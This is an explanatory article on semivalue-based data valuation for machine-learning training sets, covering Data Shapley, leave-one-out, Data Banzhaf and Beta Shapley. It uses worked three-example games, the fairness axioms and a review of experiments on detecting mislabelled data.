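# Data Shapley and Other Semivalues for Valuing Training Data

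## Training examples as contributors to a model's performance

Data valuation gives each example in a machine-learning training set a number for how much it contributes to the resulting model's performance. Semivalues are one family of such numbers, and they come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group of players earns together. An example's semivalue is a weighted average of the changes in the model's performance when that example is added to different subsets of the other examples. Semivalues differ only in how much weight they give to subsets of each size. Data Shapley is the best known, and others include Beta Shapley, Data Banzhaf and the much older leave-one-out value.

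### From a training set to a utility function

Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict an output from an input. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) describe its components with a medical example. Each of 1,000 patients supplies a medical history and a diagnosis stating whether they have heart disease, and these pairs form the training set. A learning algorithm uses the training set to produce a model, here a small neural network that predicts the diagnosis from the history. A performance measure then scores the model, here by the share of diagnoses it predicts correctly in a separate group of patients. Researchers keep this second group's records, called held-out data, out of training because a model can do well on its own training examples by memorising them.

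How much did each patient contribute to the final score? To answer, one has to know how the model would have done with other data. So one picks a subset S of the training examples, runs the same algorithm on S alone, and scores the model that comes out. The utility function u(S) is that score. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, describe it as two steps joined together:

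u(S) = score(train(S))

A training set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty set and the full set, and the utility function assigns a value to each. That means eight values for three examples and about 10³⁰¹ for the 1,000 patients, which is why much of the literature is about estimation.

Two conventions keep the table simple. The first, used in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019), sets the utility of the empty subset to zero. A real classifier with no training data still guesses right some of the time, but subtracting that baseline from every entry leaves the differences between entries unchanged, and semivalues depend only on those differences. The second convention, which we adopt for now, treats u(S) as a single fixed number. Neural networks usually start training from random settings, so two runs on the same subset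 can give different scores, and u(S) can be thought of as the average over many runs.

An "example" can also be more than one record. Ghorbani and Zou allow each contributor to supply a set of input-output pairs, so a hospital with thousands of patients can count as one player.

### What people want the values for

Payment was the first motivation in the papers that started the field. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the US. In this market, patients submit parts of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and the market has to divide the money among the patients.

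The same question now arises on a larger scale in commercial AI. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report on a pilot in which Google pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to AI-generated responses. Publishers see a monthly sum but not how Google calculates it. The pilot pays for material behind particular answers, not for training examples, so it is only a sign of demand for payment by contribution. For the training of language models, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal to pay contributors according to their Shapley values, and identifies the need to retrain the model many times as the obstacle. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes collective payment instead, on the ground that individual licensing cannot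 reach most of the content in training sets. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly in line with the values of their data, and they acknowledged that their framework leaves out privacy and people's personal connection to their data.

Finding bad labels requires less precise values, because only their order matters, and mostly the order near the bottom. An example with a wrong label gives the algorithm false information, so it tends to lower the score of the subsets it joins and get a low or negative value. A person can then check the examples from the lowest value upward and correct the mistakes.

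Other users want to choose data. An engineer with a limited computing budget may train only on the examples with the highest values, and a company that plans to collect more data may look for people who resemble its most valuable contributors. Both plans assume that examples with high values also work well together, which the individual values do not guarantee. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes Data Shapley's performance at selecting data as potentially inconsistent.

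Values can also help explain a model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, say the typical question is which training examples caused the model to make a specific prediction. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, ask the same question about generated music, where an answer would let people credit the original artists.

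To study single predictions, researchers need a finer measurement, usually called data attribution. It scores every training example against every test example, producing a table with one row per training example and one column per test example. Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) explain in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* that the average across a row estimates that training example's data value. Because averaging hides some detail, a record that helps the model with one rare disease and harms it slightly on many common ones can have a value near zero.

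### Three examples, two of them copies

A game with three training examples is small enough to write out in full. A and B are copies of the same record. C is a different and weaker example. The utility function takes these values:

| Training subset S | u(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.7 |
| A, B and C | 0.7 |

One way to picture the numbers is a test of ten held-out questions. A model with only A gets six right, and adding the copy B changes nothing. A model with only C gets two right, one of which A's model also gets right. A and C together therefore give seven correct answers and not eight. (With some real algorithms a second copy does have an effect, because it doubles the weight of the record in training. The example leaves this out.)

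Game theorists call a group of players who cooperate a coalition. In data valuation the players are training examples, so a coalition is a subset of the training set. The marginal contribution of example i to a coalition S that does not already contain it is the change in utility when i joins:

u(S with i) − u(S)

An example has one marginal contribution for each coalition of the other examples, so each example in this game has four. The table groups them by coalition size.

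| Example | Joins no one | Joins one other example | Joins both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 with B, 0.5 with C | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 with A, 0.5 with C | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 with A, 0.1 with B | 0.1 |

C's contribution hardly varies, but A's varies between 0.6 and zero, depending almost entirely on whether B is already present. Bai and Zhi (2026) start from this dependence in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* They treat an example's value as a function of the other examples present, so any single number for it must be a summary.

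### What leave-one-out measures

The simplest summary uses only the last column. The leave-one-out value of an example is the performance lost when one removes that example from the full training set and trains again:

u(all examples) − u(all examples except i)

Statisticians were measuring the effect of deleting single observations long before anyone applied game theory to training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to work on linear regression by R. Dennis Cook in 1977 and by Cook and Sanford Weisberg in 1982, who called it case deletion diagnostics. They wanted to find single observations that influenced a fitted line too strongly. The method works with any kind of model, and a layperson can understand it. But for n examples it requires n + 1 trainings, one on the full set and one with each example removed, which is far too many for a large neural network. The results can also be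 noisy, because the effect of deleting one example among thousands may be smaller than the ordinary variation between two training runs.

In the three-example game, leave-one-out gives A and B a value of 0 each and C a value of 0.1. A and B are copies, so removing one has no effect while the other remains. Removing both lowers the utility by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2. A market that divided its revenue in proportion to leave-one-out values would pay everything to the owner of C, the weakest of the three examples.

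The same problem arises with examples that are not exact copies but have the same effect on the model. Brajovic and colleagues construct a data set of eight points in four clusters of three, two, two and one points. The model classifies a cluster's test points correctly as long as at least one training point from that cluster remains. Leave-one-out gives a positive value to the single point in the smallest cluster and zero to the other seven, although losing any whole cluster causes errors. In Bai and Zhi's model, if every group of interchangeable examples has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero, however good the trained model is. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a milder form of the effect in the wider literature, where a group of related examples often has more influence than the sum of its members' individual influences.

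The leave-one-out value measures exactly how a model's performance changes when one example is removed and all the others stay. That may be all someone needs to know when deciding whether to honour a single patient's request for deletion. But it fails as a way to share credit, because sharing credit requires some account of how A and B affect performance when they are not both present.

### Why average over many coalitions

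Suppose the owner of the data had collected the records one at a time. Whichever of A and B arrived first would have raised the utility by 0.6 or 0.5, depending on whether C was already there, and the other would later have added nothing. The two records are identical, so the data give no reason to favour either order. Leave-one-out in effect treats each copy as the late arrival and gives neither of them credit. An average over coalitions also includes the cases where each copy comes first, so A and B get a positive value if the average gives some weight to the empty coalition or to the coalition of C alone.

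It is harder to settle how much weight these cases deserve, and there is a serious argument for giving them little. No one intends to deploy a model trained on one or two records. Diehl and Wilson point out that the learning task specifies only what the algorithm does with the full data set, while a semivalue usually also depends on what it does with very small subsets. In their example, a company fits an ordinary least-squares regression with 100 input variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the method has no unique solution, so the analyst has to invent a rule, either switching to a different form of regression for the small subsets or giving them all the same utility as no data. Either choice is defensible, and the values can change with it. Averaging therefore fixes the problem with copies, but it brings in models that exist only for the calculation. Semivalues handle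 this tradeoff differently, since some give small subsets much more weight than others do.

### A value belongs to an example in its setting

Every value is computed from u, so it depends on everything that went into u. Ghorbani and Zou stress that they do not assign a universal value to data. A patient's record may be more valuable for a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, than for a neural network. If the task changes from predicting whether someone will develop heart disease to predicting the age at which it begins, the values should change too. In a test by Jia and colleagues, training images altered to mislead a model became more valuable as the held-out data included more such images.

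A training example's value depends just as much on the other examples in the training set. Removing B from the three-example game, which leaves A and C, raises the leave-one-out value of A from 0 to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, even though A itself, the algorithm and the test stay the same. The value of 0.5 is therefore specific to a particular data set and model, and a contributor cannot assume that the record would have the same value to another buyer.

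Ghorbani and Zou regard this dependence as reasonable and desirable, and it is for someone debugging one model. It is more awkward when money is involved, because someone must choose the performance measure, and Diehl and Wilson argue that this choice always involves a judgement about which errors matter.

### The two papers of 2019

Economists and computer scientists had applied cooperative game theory to personal data before 2019. Jia and colleagues cite earlier studies that proposed setting fair compensation with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's earnings that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Those studies used simple utility functions, modelled on networks or recommendation systems, for which the Shapley value has an explicit formula. Two groups of researchers then replaced these functions with the measured performance of a trained model.

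Jia and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley and ETH Zurich, released their paper in February 2019. No formula gives the Shapley value for a general machine-learning model, and the exact calculation requires a training run for every subset of the data, so they concentrated on faster ways to approximate it. Ghorbani and Zou, at Stanford, followed in April. They described the work of Jia and colleagues as parallel to theirs, proposed their own approximations, and focused more on demonstrating uses of the values on medical records and images. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that June under the title *Data Shapley*, a name that remained in use. In August, *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) added an exact calculation for one simple class of models.

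Marginal contributions can be averaged in many ways. Both groups chose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions.

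## The fairness axioms, Data Shapley and the semivalue family

The fairness conditions behind the Shapley value, which game theorists call axioms, are rules about how values must depend on the utility function. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) lists four: linearity, null player, symmetry and efficiency. Below, φᵢ(u) is the value of example i when the utility function is u.

### The four axioms

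Linearity requires that values add when utility functions add, and that multiplying a utility function by a number multiplies every value by the same number:

φᵢ(a·u + b·v) = a·φᵢ(u) + b·φᵢ(v)

The usual justification comes from how people score models. Accuracy on a test set is an average over single test points, so each test point has its own utility function, which is 1 if the model trained on S gets that point right and 0 otherwise. Ghorbani and Zou argue that a record's value for predicting two test points together should be the sum of its values for predicting each. *DeRDaVa* (2023) applies the rule to whole sets of held-out data, so that merging several sets should give each record the average of its values on the separate sets. AIhub's *what is my data worth* (2020) uses it to value data for several tasks at once by adding their utility functions.

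The null player axiom requires that an example have a value of zero if it does not change the utility of any coalition it joins. Kwon and Zou, like many others, state a stronger form, in which an example that adds the same amount c to the utility of every coalition it joins has the value c. A blank record that the training algorithm skips is a null player. In the three-example game, B is not a null player because it adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, although it adds nothing when A is present.

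Symmetry requires two examples to have equal values if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither has the same effect on performance, as with A and B. Only these effects count, so the examples need not look alike, and it doesn't matter who contributed them or what they cost to collect.

Efficiency requires the values of all the examples to add up to the utility of the full training set. In the three-example game, the values of A, B and C must add up to 0.7. This relies on the convention that the empty subset has utility zero. If the empty subset is given the score of a blind guess instead, the values add up to the full set's improvement over that guess.

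### Two ways to write the Shapley value

Data Shapley, the Shapley value applied to training examples, is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. One way to write it is as an average over coalition sizes. Let mᵢ(s) be the mean of example i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of size s. With n examples, s runs from 0 to n − 1, and

φᵢ(u) = [mᵢ(0) + mᵢ(1) + … + mᵢ(n−1)] / n

A adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, 0 or 0.5 to a coalition of one, and 0 to the coalition of B and C. Its mean contributions at the three coalition sizes are therefore 0.6, 0.25 and 0, and its value is their average, 0.85/3 = 0.283. B has the same value. C's mean contributions are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so its value is 0.4/3 = 0.133. The three values add up to 0.7.

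The other way is to imagine the examples arriving one at a time in random order, with each receiving the change in utility at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Three examples can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
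| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.133 |

The two calculations agree because an example in a random order is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other possible number of examples ahead of it. Given that number, every coalition of that size is equally likely to be the one ahead. The table also shows efficiency, since each row adds up to 0.7 and therefore the averages do too. Each row has this total because the changes along any order lead from the empty set to the full set.

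### What remains without efficiency

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) asked which rules remain if one drops efficiency. They considered efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but they were interested in values that describe a player's prospects in a certain role, where there may be nothing to divide.

They kept linearity and symmetry and added two conditions, projection and monotonicity. Projection applies to additive utilities, in which each example adds a fixed amount whatever else is present, and requires each example's value to equal that amount. The stronger form of the null player axiom implies projection. Monotonicity requires that if adding data never lowers the utility, no example has a negative value. The 1981 journal version of *Value Theory Without Efficiency* defines a semivalue as a "symmetric positive linear operator" that leaves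 additive games fixed.

Their representation theorem covers every rule of this kind. For a fixed number n of examples, a rule satisfies the four conditions exactly when there are size weights p(0), …, p(n−1), none of them negative and together summing to one, such that

φᵢ(u) = p(0)·mᵢ(0) + p(1)·mᵢ(1) + … + p(n−1)·mᵢ(n−1)

Each part of the formula follows from the conditions. Linearity makes the value a weighted sum of the utilities u(S). An example that never changes the utility must have a value of zero, so these utilities must pair up into marginal contributions. Symmetry gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight. An example that always adds c must have a value of c, and since mᵢ(s) = c at every size, the weights must sum to one.

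Monotonicity rules out negative weights. To prove this, Dubey and colleagues use a utility that is 0 for coalitions of up to k examples and 1 for all larger ones. An example contributes 1 when it joins exactly k others and 0 otherwise, so its value is p(k). If p(k) were negative, every example would have a negative value even though adding data never lowers utility. The same happens to A in the three-example game with weights −1, 1 and 1. These weights sum to one and give a rule that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom, but A's value is −0.6 + 0.25 + 0 = −0.35, even though adding A never lowers performance.

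Not all machine-learning papers include this condition. Kwon and Zou define a semivalue by linearity, null player and symmetry alone, and their version of the theorem allows negative weights. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) credits the theorem to Dubey and colleagues but also leaves out the condition on signs. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* and *DeRDaVa* include monotonicity. The best-known semivalues all have non-negative weights, so the difference affects only which other values count as semivalues.

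The theorem for a fixed n treats each dataset size separately, so the weights for 100 examples need not be related to those for 101. Dubey and colleagues therefore also studied rules that work for every n, where adding an example that never contributes must leave all the other values unchanged. Each such rule corresponds to one probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The value of i is its expected marginal contribution to a coalition formed by drawing a number t from this distribution and including every other example independently with probability t. Data Shapley draws t uniformly between 0 and 1, Data Banzhaf fixes it at one half, and leave-one-out fixes it at 1. The fixed-n theorem allows the weights 0, 1 and 0 for three examples, but no rule that works for every n can produce them, because independent draws from two examples will sometimes include both or neither.

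### Why efficiency forces equal weights

Only one semivalue, the Shapley value, also satisfies efficiency. To see why in the three-example game, one can add the formulas for the values of A, B and C and group the terms that contain the same utility.

- u(A) has weight p(0) in the value of A. It has weight −p(1)/2 in the values of B and C, since each of them can join A. Its total weight is p(0) − p(1).
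- u(A and B) has weight p(1)/2 in the values of A and B and weight −p(2) in the value of C. Its total weight is p(1) − p(2).

Efficiency requires the values to sum to the utility of the full set, whatever the utilities of the smaller subsets are. Both differences must therefore be zero, so the three weights must be equal. The same cancellation happens for any n. Data Shapley's equal weights thus follow from efficiency and need no separate argument that small and large coalitions matter equally.

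Kwon and Zou prove more generally that two semivalues with the same total for every utility function are identical. Choosing what the values should add up to for every utility function therefore determines the weights.

### Size weights of the main semivalues

Formulas from different papers are hard to compare because some assign a weight to each coalition and others to each coalition size. Data Banzhaf weights every coalition equally, but there are many more middle-sized coalitions than very small or very large ones, so its weights by size form a bell shape. Data Shapley weights every size equally, so its weights for individual coalitions are very unequal. With 1,000 examples, the empty coalition has as much weight as all of the roughly 10²⁹⁹ coalitions of size 500 combined.

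All the weights can be converted to p(s). Write (n−1 choose s) for the number of coalitions of size s among the other n − 1 examples. Dubey and colleagues give the weight of a single coalition, so one multiplies by (n−1 choose s). Kwon and Zou and Wang and Jia number the sizes from 1 to n and scale their weights w to a total of n instead of one, which makes the conversion

p(s) = (n−1 choose s) · w(s+1) / n

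The "importance weights" in *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) are already p(s), as are the coefficients in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*

Beta Shapley has two positive parameters, α and β, and draws the inclusion probability t from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. A larger α moves weight to small coalitions, and a larger β moves it to large ones. In the table, B(x, y) is the Beta function, which for whole numbers equals (x−1)!(y−1)!/(x+y−1)!.

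| Semivalue | p(s) for n examples | p(0), p(1), p(2) for three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 at s = n−1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Data Shapley | 1/n | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Data Banzhaf | (n−1 choose s) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Beta Shapley (α, β) | (n−1 choose s) · B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β) | for (4, 1): 0.667, 0.267, 0.067; for (1, 4): 0.067, 0.267, 0.667 |

With α = β = 1, Beta Shapley is the same as Data Shapley. As β grows with α held at 1, it approaches leave-one-out. Applying each set of weights to the three-example game gives these values:

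| Semivalue | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.32 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.675 |
| Data Shapley | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.7 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.167 | 1.1 |

The weights affect the examples' ranking as well as their values. C ranks first under leave-one-out, ties with A and B under Beta Shapley (1, 4), and comes last under the other three. All five rules satisfy linearity, null player, symmetry and monotonicity, so those axioms do not determine whether A or C is more valuable.

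### Is Data Shapley the fair value?

The argument that it is has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The utility function contains everything that matters for dividing credit among the examples.
2. A fair division satisfies linearity, null player, symmetry and efficiency.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies these four axioms.
4. Therefore each example's fair value is its Data Shapley value.

The Shapley value's uniqueness is a theorem, so any doubt has to concern the utility function or the axioms. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* questions the utility function. Setting up the game takes many decisions that are not part of the learning task. If the values are sensitive to those decisions, the axioms cannot guarantee a fair result, because they only govern how to divide credit within a game that has already been chosen.

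Efficiency is the most disputed of the axioms. It makes sense when there is a total to divide, such as a company's profit, but nobody has to divide a model's accuracy. In the lecture slides *Equitable Valuation of Data*, Ghorbani imagines a hospital whose data raise a company's accuracy at detecting melanoma from 60% to 80%, and asks what the company should pay. The answer depends on how accuracy turns into revenue. If no clinic would buy a detector below 90%, the extra 20 points might earn nothing. Efficiency is a natural requirement if utility is defined as revenue instead, but the resulting values may differ from the accuracy-based ones by more than a scale factor.

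Kwon and Zou also object that many users need only a ranking, and multiplying every value by the same positive number changes the total but not the order. Wang and Jia agree. This is true, but it does not by itself justify other weights. If the values need only add up to some fixed multiple of the full set's utility, the cancellation above still forces equal weights at every size. The only rules left are multiples of Data Shapley, and all the positive multiples produce the same ranking. Choosing different weights requires another reason, such as the noise in marginal contributions to large coalitions (Kwon and Zou's) or the randomness of training (Wang and Jia's).

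Linearity is easiest to defend when performance is plain accuracy. The three-example game was based on a test of ten questions. A model gets five of them right if its training data include A or B, a sixth if they include any of the three examples, and a seventh only if they include C. It always misses the other three. We can treat each question as a separate game. A and B split the credit equally for each of the first five questions, all three examples share the sixth equally, and C takes full credit for the seventh. Averaged over the ten questions, A's value is (5 × 1/2 + 1/3)/10 = 0.283 and C's is (1/3 + 1)/10 = 0.133, the same as before.

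Adding up scores on separate questions is less reasonable when the usefulness of one answer depends on the others. A hospital might have no use for a model unless it can diagnose two related diseases. The hospital's utility is then 1 when both diagnoses are right and 0 otherwise, which is not a sum of separate scores for the two diseases. The F1 score, a common measure for classifiers, is not a sum over test points either, because it is a ratio of counts over the whole test set. Linearity still applies formally to these utilities, but Ghorbani and Zou's argument for it relies on adding up test points, so it does not justify linearity here.

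The uniqueness theorem also uses linearity for more than adding scores across test points. A standard proof breaks the utility function into simple games in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains a given group and 0 if it does not. In each simple game, the null player axiom gives outsiders nothing, symmetry gives the group's members equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 1. Linearity then combines the results. For A, the calculation is 0.6 − 0.6/2 − 0.1/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.283. The first subtraction is A's half of the 0.6 lost because the two copies overlap. Someone could accept adding scores across test points but still doubt that fairness in these artificial games should determine what is fair in the real one.

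Symmetry is less controversial, but it discards information. Because all coalitions of one size have the same weight, a semivalue depends on the utility function only through the averages mᵢ(s). *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) proves that, in general, even all the semivalues together cannot identify the utility function. With n examples, the utility can change in 2ⁿ − n² + n − 2 independent ways without changing any semivalue. That number is zero for three examples but 932 for ten, out of 1,023 independent ways to change the utility. Symmetry causes this loss, because a family of rules that allows players unequal weights can recover the whole function and still satisfy efficiency.

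### A gap in the original uniqueness claim

In their preprint, Ghorbani and Zou derived Data Shapley from the basic form of the null player axiom, symmetry, and the additive part of linearity, without assuming efficiency. They nevertheless claimed that any valuation with these three properties must be a constant multiple of the Data Shapley formula, and that leave-one-out does not satisfy all three.

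Neither claim is correct. Leave-one-out is the difference between two utilities, with and without i. If i never changes performance, the difference is zero. If i and j have the same effect on every coalition, they have the same effect on the coalition of all the other examples, so removing either one leaves the same utility. If two scores are added, their differences add too. Leave-one-out therefore has all three properties, but its values in the three-example game (0, 0 and 0.1) are not a multiple of the Data Shapley values (0.283, 0.283 and 0.133). Data Banzhaf and all other semivalues also have the three properties.

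The mistake is in the proof, which relies on Shapley's 1953 theorem and describes Shapley's conditions as mathematically equivalent to the three listed. But the theorem also requires efficiency, meaning that the values add up to what all the players earn together. The constant in Ghorbani and Zou's formula cannot replace this condition, because it only scales the values, while efficiency also fixes the relative weights of different coalition sizes.

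In the conference version, Ghorbani and Zou still wrote that Data Shapley "uniquely satisfies three natural properties", although their abstract has "several" instead of "three". In later slides, Ghorbani called it the only data value that satisfies "these 3 properties". AIhub's account of the same idea does include efficiency, under the name group rationality. In a later paper, Zou and Kwon listed efficiency as a fourth axiom and used the other three to define semivalues.

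Adding efficiency fixes the theorem without changing the Data Shapley formula. It also weakens the preprint's case against leave-one-out, because efficiency is the only one of the four axioms that leave-one-out violates. The other objections are that leave-one-out gives no credit to copies and that it was worse at finding mislabelled examples in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments. In the published paper, they also accepted that their properties may not be desirable in every machine-learning setting and that some may need different ones.

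## Beta Shapley and the case for weighting small subsets

Kwon and Zou argue that an example's contributions to large coalitions are so small, compared with the chance variation in them, that they mostly add noise to Data Shapley's equally weighted average. Beta Shapley therefore moves weight towards smaller coalitions.

### Why the signal fades in large coalitions

The argument concerns mᵢ(s), the mean of example i's marginal contributions to coalitions of size s. Kwon and Zou hold i fixed and treat the other n − 1 examples as a random draw from a larger population, so mᵢ(s) varies from draw to draw. The signal is the absolute value of the average of mᵢ(s) over all such draws, and the noise is the standard deviation of mᵢ(s).

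The signal shrinks because a model that has already learned from many examples gains little from one more. If the utility is based on the log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct outputs, a marginal contribution is of order 1/s² under mild conditions. Doubling the coalition size s then cuts the contribution to about a quarter.

The noise depends on how much the coalitions overlap. From 200 examples one can form 20 separate coalitions of 10, but any two coalitions of 150 have at least 100 members in common. Averaging over large coalitions therefore cancels less of the chance variation. To state this precisely, let j = s + 1, and let ζ₁ be the variance in i's expected marginal contribution that comes from a single member of the coalition. Then

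Var(mᵢ(s)) ≈ j²ζ₁/n

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as n grows, provided that the coalition size grows more slowly than √n and the variance of one marginal contribution, divided by jζ₁, stays bounded.

The noise does not have to rise with coalition size, despite the factor j², because ζ₁ also depends on j, as each member matters less in a larger coalition. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* that an example's mean contribution falls roughly as 1/sᵃ, with a usually between 1 and 1.5, and that the variance of its single contributions falls roughly as 1/sᵇ. With these rates, Kwon and Zou's result implies that the signal-to-noise ratio falls whenever b is less than 2a + 1. The ratio can therefore fall even while the noise is shrinking, as long as the signal shrinks faster.

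The theorem does not cover the large coalitions that Kwon and Zou want to give less weight. It applies only to coalition sizes that grow more slowly than √n, which are a vanishing share of the data as n grows. For 200 examples, √n is about 14. The evidence for larger coalitions is experimental. In simulations with 500 examples, one of regression and one of classification, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as coalitions grew. Kwon and Zou also checked the boundedness condition only numerically.

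In a second experiment, Kwon and Zou flipped the labels of a random 10% of 200 training examples and used the accuracy of a logistic regression as the utility. In small coalitions, the correctly labelled examples contributed clearly more than the mislabelled ones. Above a coalition size of about 150, the 95% confidence bands of the two groups overlapped on all four data sets shown. This is plausible because one wrong label among ten examples can change the fitted model substantially, but it has much less effect among 150. Data Shapley gives a quarter of its weight to coalitions of 150 or more.

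What counts as noise depends on the purpose. In the three-example game, A adds nothing to the coalition of B and C because B is a copy of A. Kwon and Zou's framework treats B's presence as an accident of sampling, which makes sense for judging whether A is a good record in general. But when someone has to divide credit within this data set, averaging away B's presence loses information about the data being valued.

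### From the Beta distribution to size weights

The Beta distribution from which Beta Shapley draws its inclusion probability t has a density proportional to t^(β−1)·(1−t)^(α−1). For a given t, one particular coalition of size s forms with probability t^s·(1−t)^(n−1−s). Averaging over t gives

∫₀¹ t^s (1−t)^(n−1−s) · t^(β−1) (1−t)^(α−1) / B(α, β) dt = B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β)

Multiplying by (n−1 choose s) gives the size weight p(s). When α = β = 1, the right-hand side is s!(n−1−s)!/n!, so p(s) = 1/n for every s, which is Data Shapley.

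The average of t is β/(α+β), so a coalition contains that share of the other examples on average. The share is one fifth for Beta(4,1) and one seventeenth for Beta(16,1). Raising α with β held at 1 moves t towards 0, where an example's value is the utility of that example alone. Raising β with α held at 1 moves t towards 1, where the value is the leave-one-out value.

For Beta(4,1) the density is 4(1−t)³. In the three-example game, the chance that neither of the other examples joins is (1−t)², which averages 4/6 = 0.667. The chance that exactly one joins averages 4/15 = 0.267, and the chance that both join averages 1/15 = 0.067. The values are then

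- A and B: 0.667 × 0.6 + 0.267 × 0.25 + 0.067 × 0 = 0.467
- C: 0.667 × 0.2 + 0.267 × 0.1 + 0.067 × 0.1 = 0.167

The values of A and B add up to 0.933, although the full set scores only 0.7. This is because two thirds of the weight falls on the empty coalition, where each copy is measured without the other.

### Kwon and Zou's experiments

Kwon and Zou compared the weights on 15 classification data sets, using logistic regression, 200 training examples from each data set and 50 repetitions. In the first task, they flipped 10% of the labels and tried to find the mislabelled examples. They split the values into two clusters and flagged every example whose value was at or below the mean of the lower cluster. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. In the second task, they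 drew 50 of the 200 examples, favouring those with high values and excluding those with negative values, and trained a model on them. The table shows averages over the 15 data sets, along with the average coalition size that each set of weights implies for 200 examples.

| Weights | Average coalition size | F1 for label errors | Accuracy with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only coalitions of one | 1 | 0.442 | 0.750 |
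| Beta(16,1) | 12 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 40 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 100 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 159 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Beta(1,16) | 187 | 0.228 | not tested |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | – | 0.722 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving weight away from large coalitions. Data Shapley's F1 score was more than twice that of leave-one-out, and Beta(16,1) scored 0.047 higher than Data Shapley. In subsampling, Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) beat Data Shapley by less than one percentage point, while weights that favour large coalitions did worse than random selection. Using only coalitions of one was slightly worse than Beta(16,1) on both tasks, which Kwon and Zou attribute to training runs that failed with so little data.

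They also tested the methods on real label mistakes in CIFAR100, a collection of small images, using ten pairs of easily confused classes. Beta(16,1) had the highest mean F1 score, 0.225. On the three pairs with the most mistakes, all of them kinds of tree, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a method designed specifically to find label errors.

The last two tasks changed the training set step by step. Kwon and Zou started from 10 random examples and added the most valuable ones first, then started from all 200 and removed the least valuable first. They added up the change in accuracy over the first 100 steps. Beta(16,1) was most often the best method for adding, and Data Shapley for removing. They attribute the removal result to starting from the full set, where contributions to large coalitions matter. This is consistent with the average coalition sizes, since Beta(16,1) mostly measures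 what an example adds to about a dozen others, close to the 10 that the adding task starts from. The experiments therefore do not support favoring small coalitions for every purpose.

### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

Two later comparisons of label-error detection reached different results. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (2023), Li and Yu flipped 20% of the labels in training sets of 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Beta(16,1) had a higher F1 score than Data Shapley on 19 of the 20 data sets, often by a wide margin, such as 0.682 against 0.390 on the cpu data set. They also tested values that fix t instead of drawing it. On 13 of the 20 data sets the best choice was t = 0.05, the smallest nonzero value they tried, which also favours small coalitions. However, they picked the best t after seeing the scores, so its score is the best available in hindsight.

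Wang and Jia used neural networks, whose performance varies from one training run to the next. Of the nine data sets on which they report both methods, Data Shapley had a higher F1 score than Beta(16,1) on seven, including 0.44 against 0.26 on the Pol data set. One of the seven rows may contain a copying error, because it gives the same figures for opposite parameter settings. Without it, Data Shapley still leads on six of eight. The advantage of small coalitions thus seems to depend on the model and the training method. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, note that the variance of the utility itself is typically high on small subsets, and more so for models with more capacity, which may explain this dependence. They cite a proposal to leave the smallest and largest coalitions out of the average.

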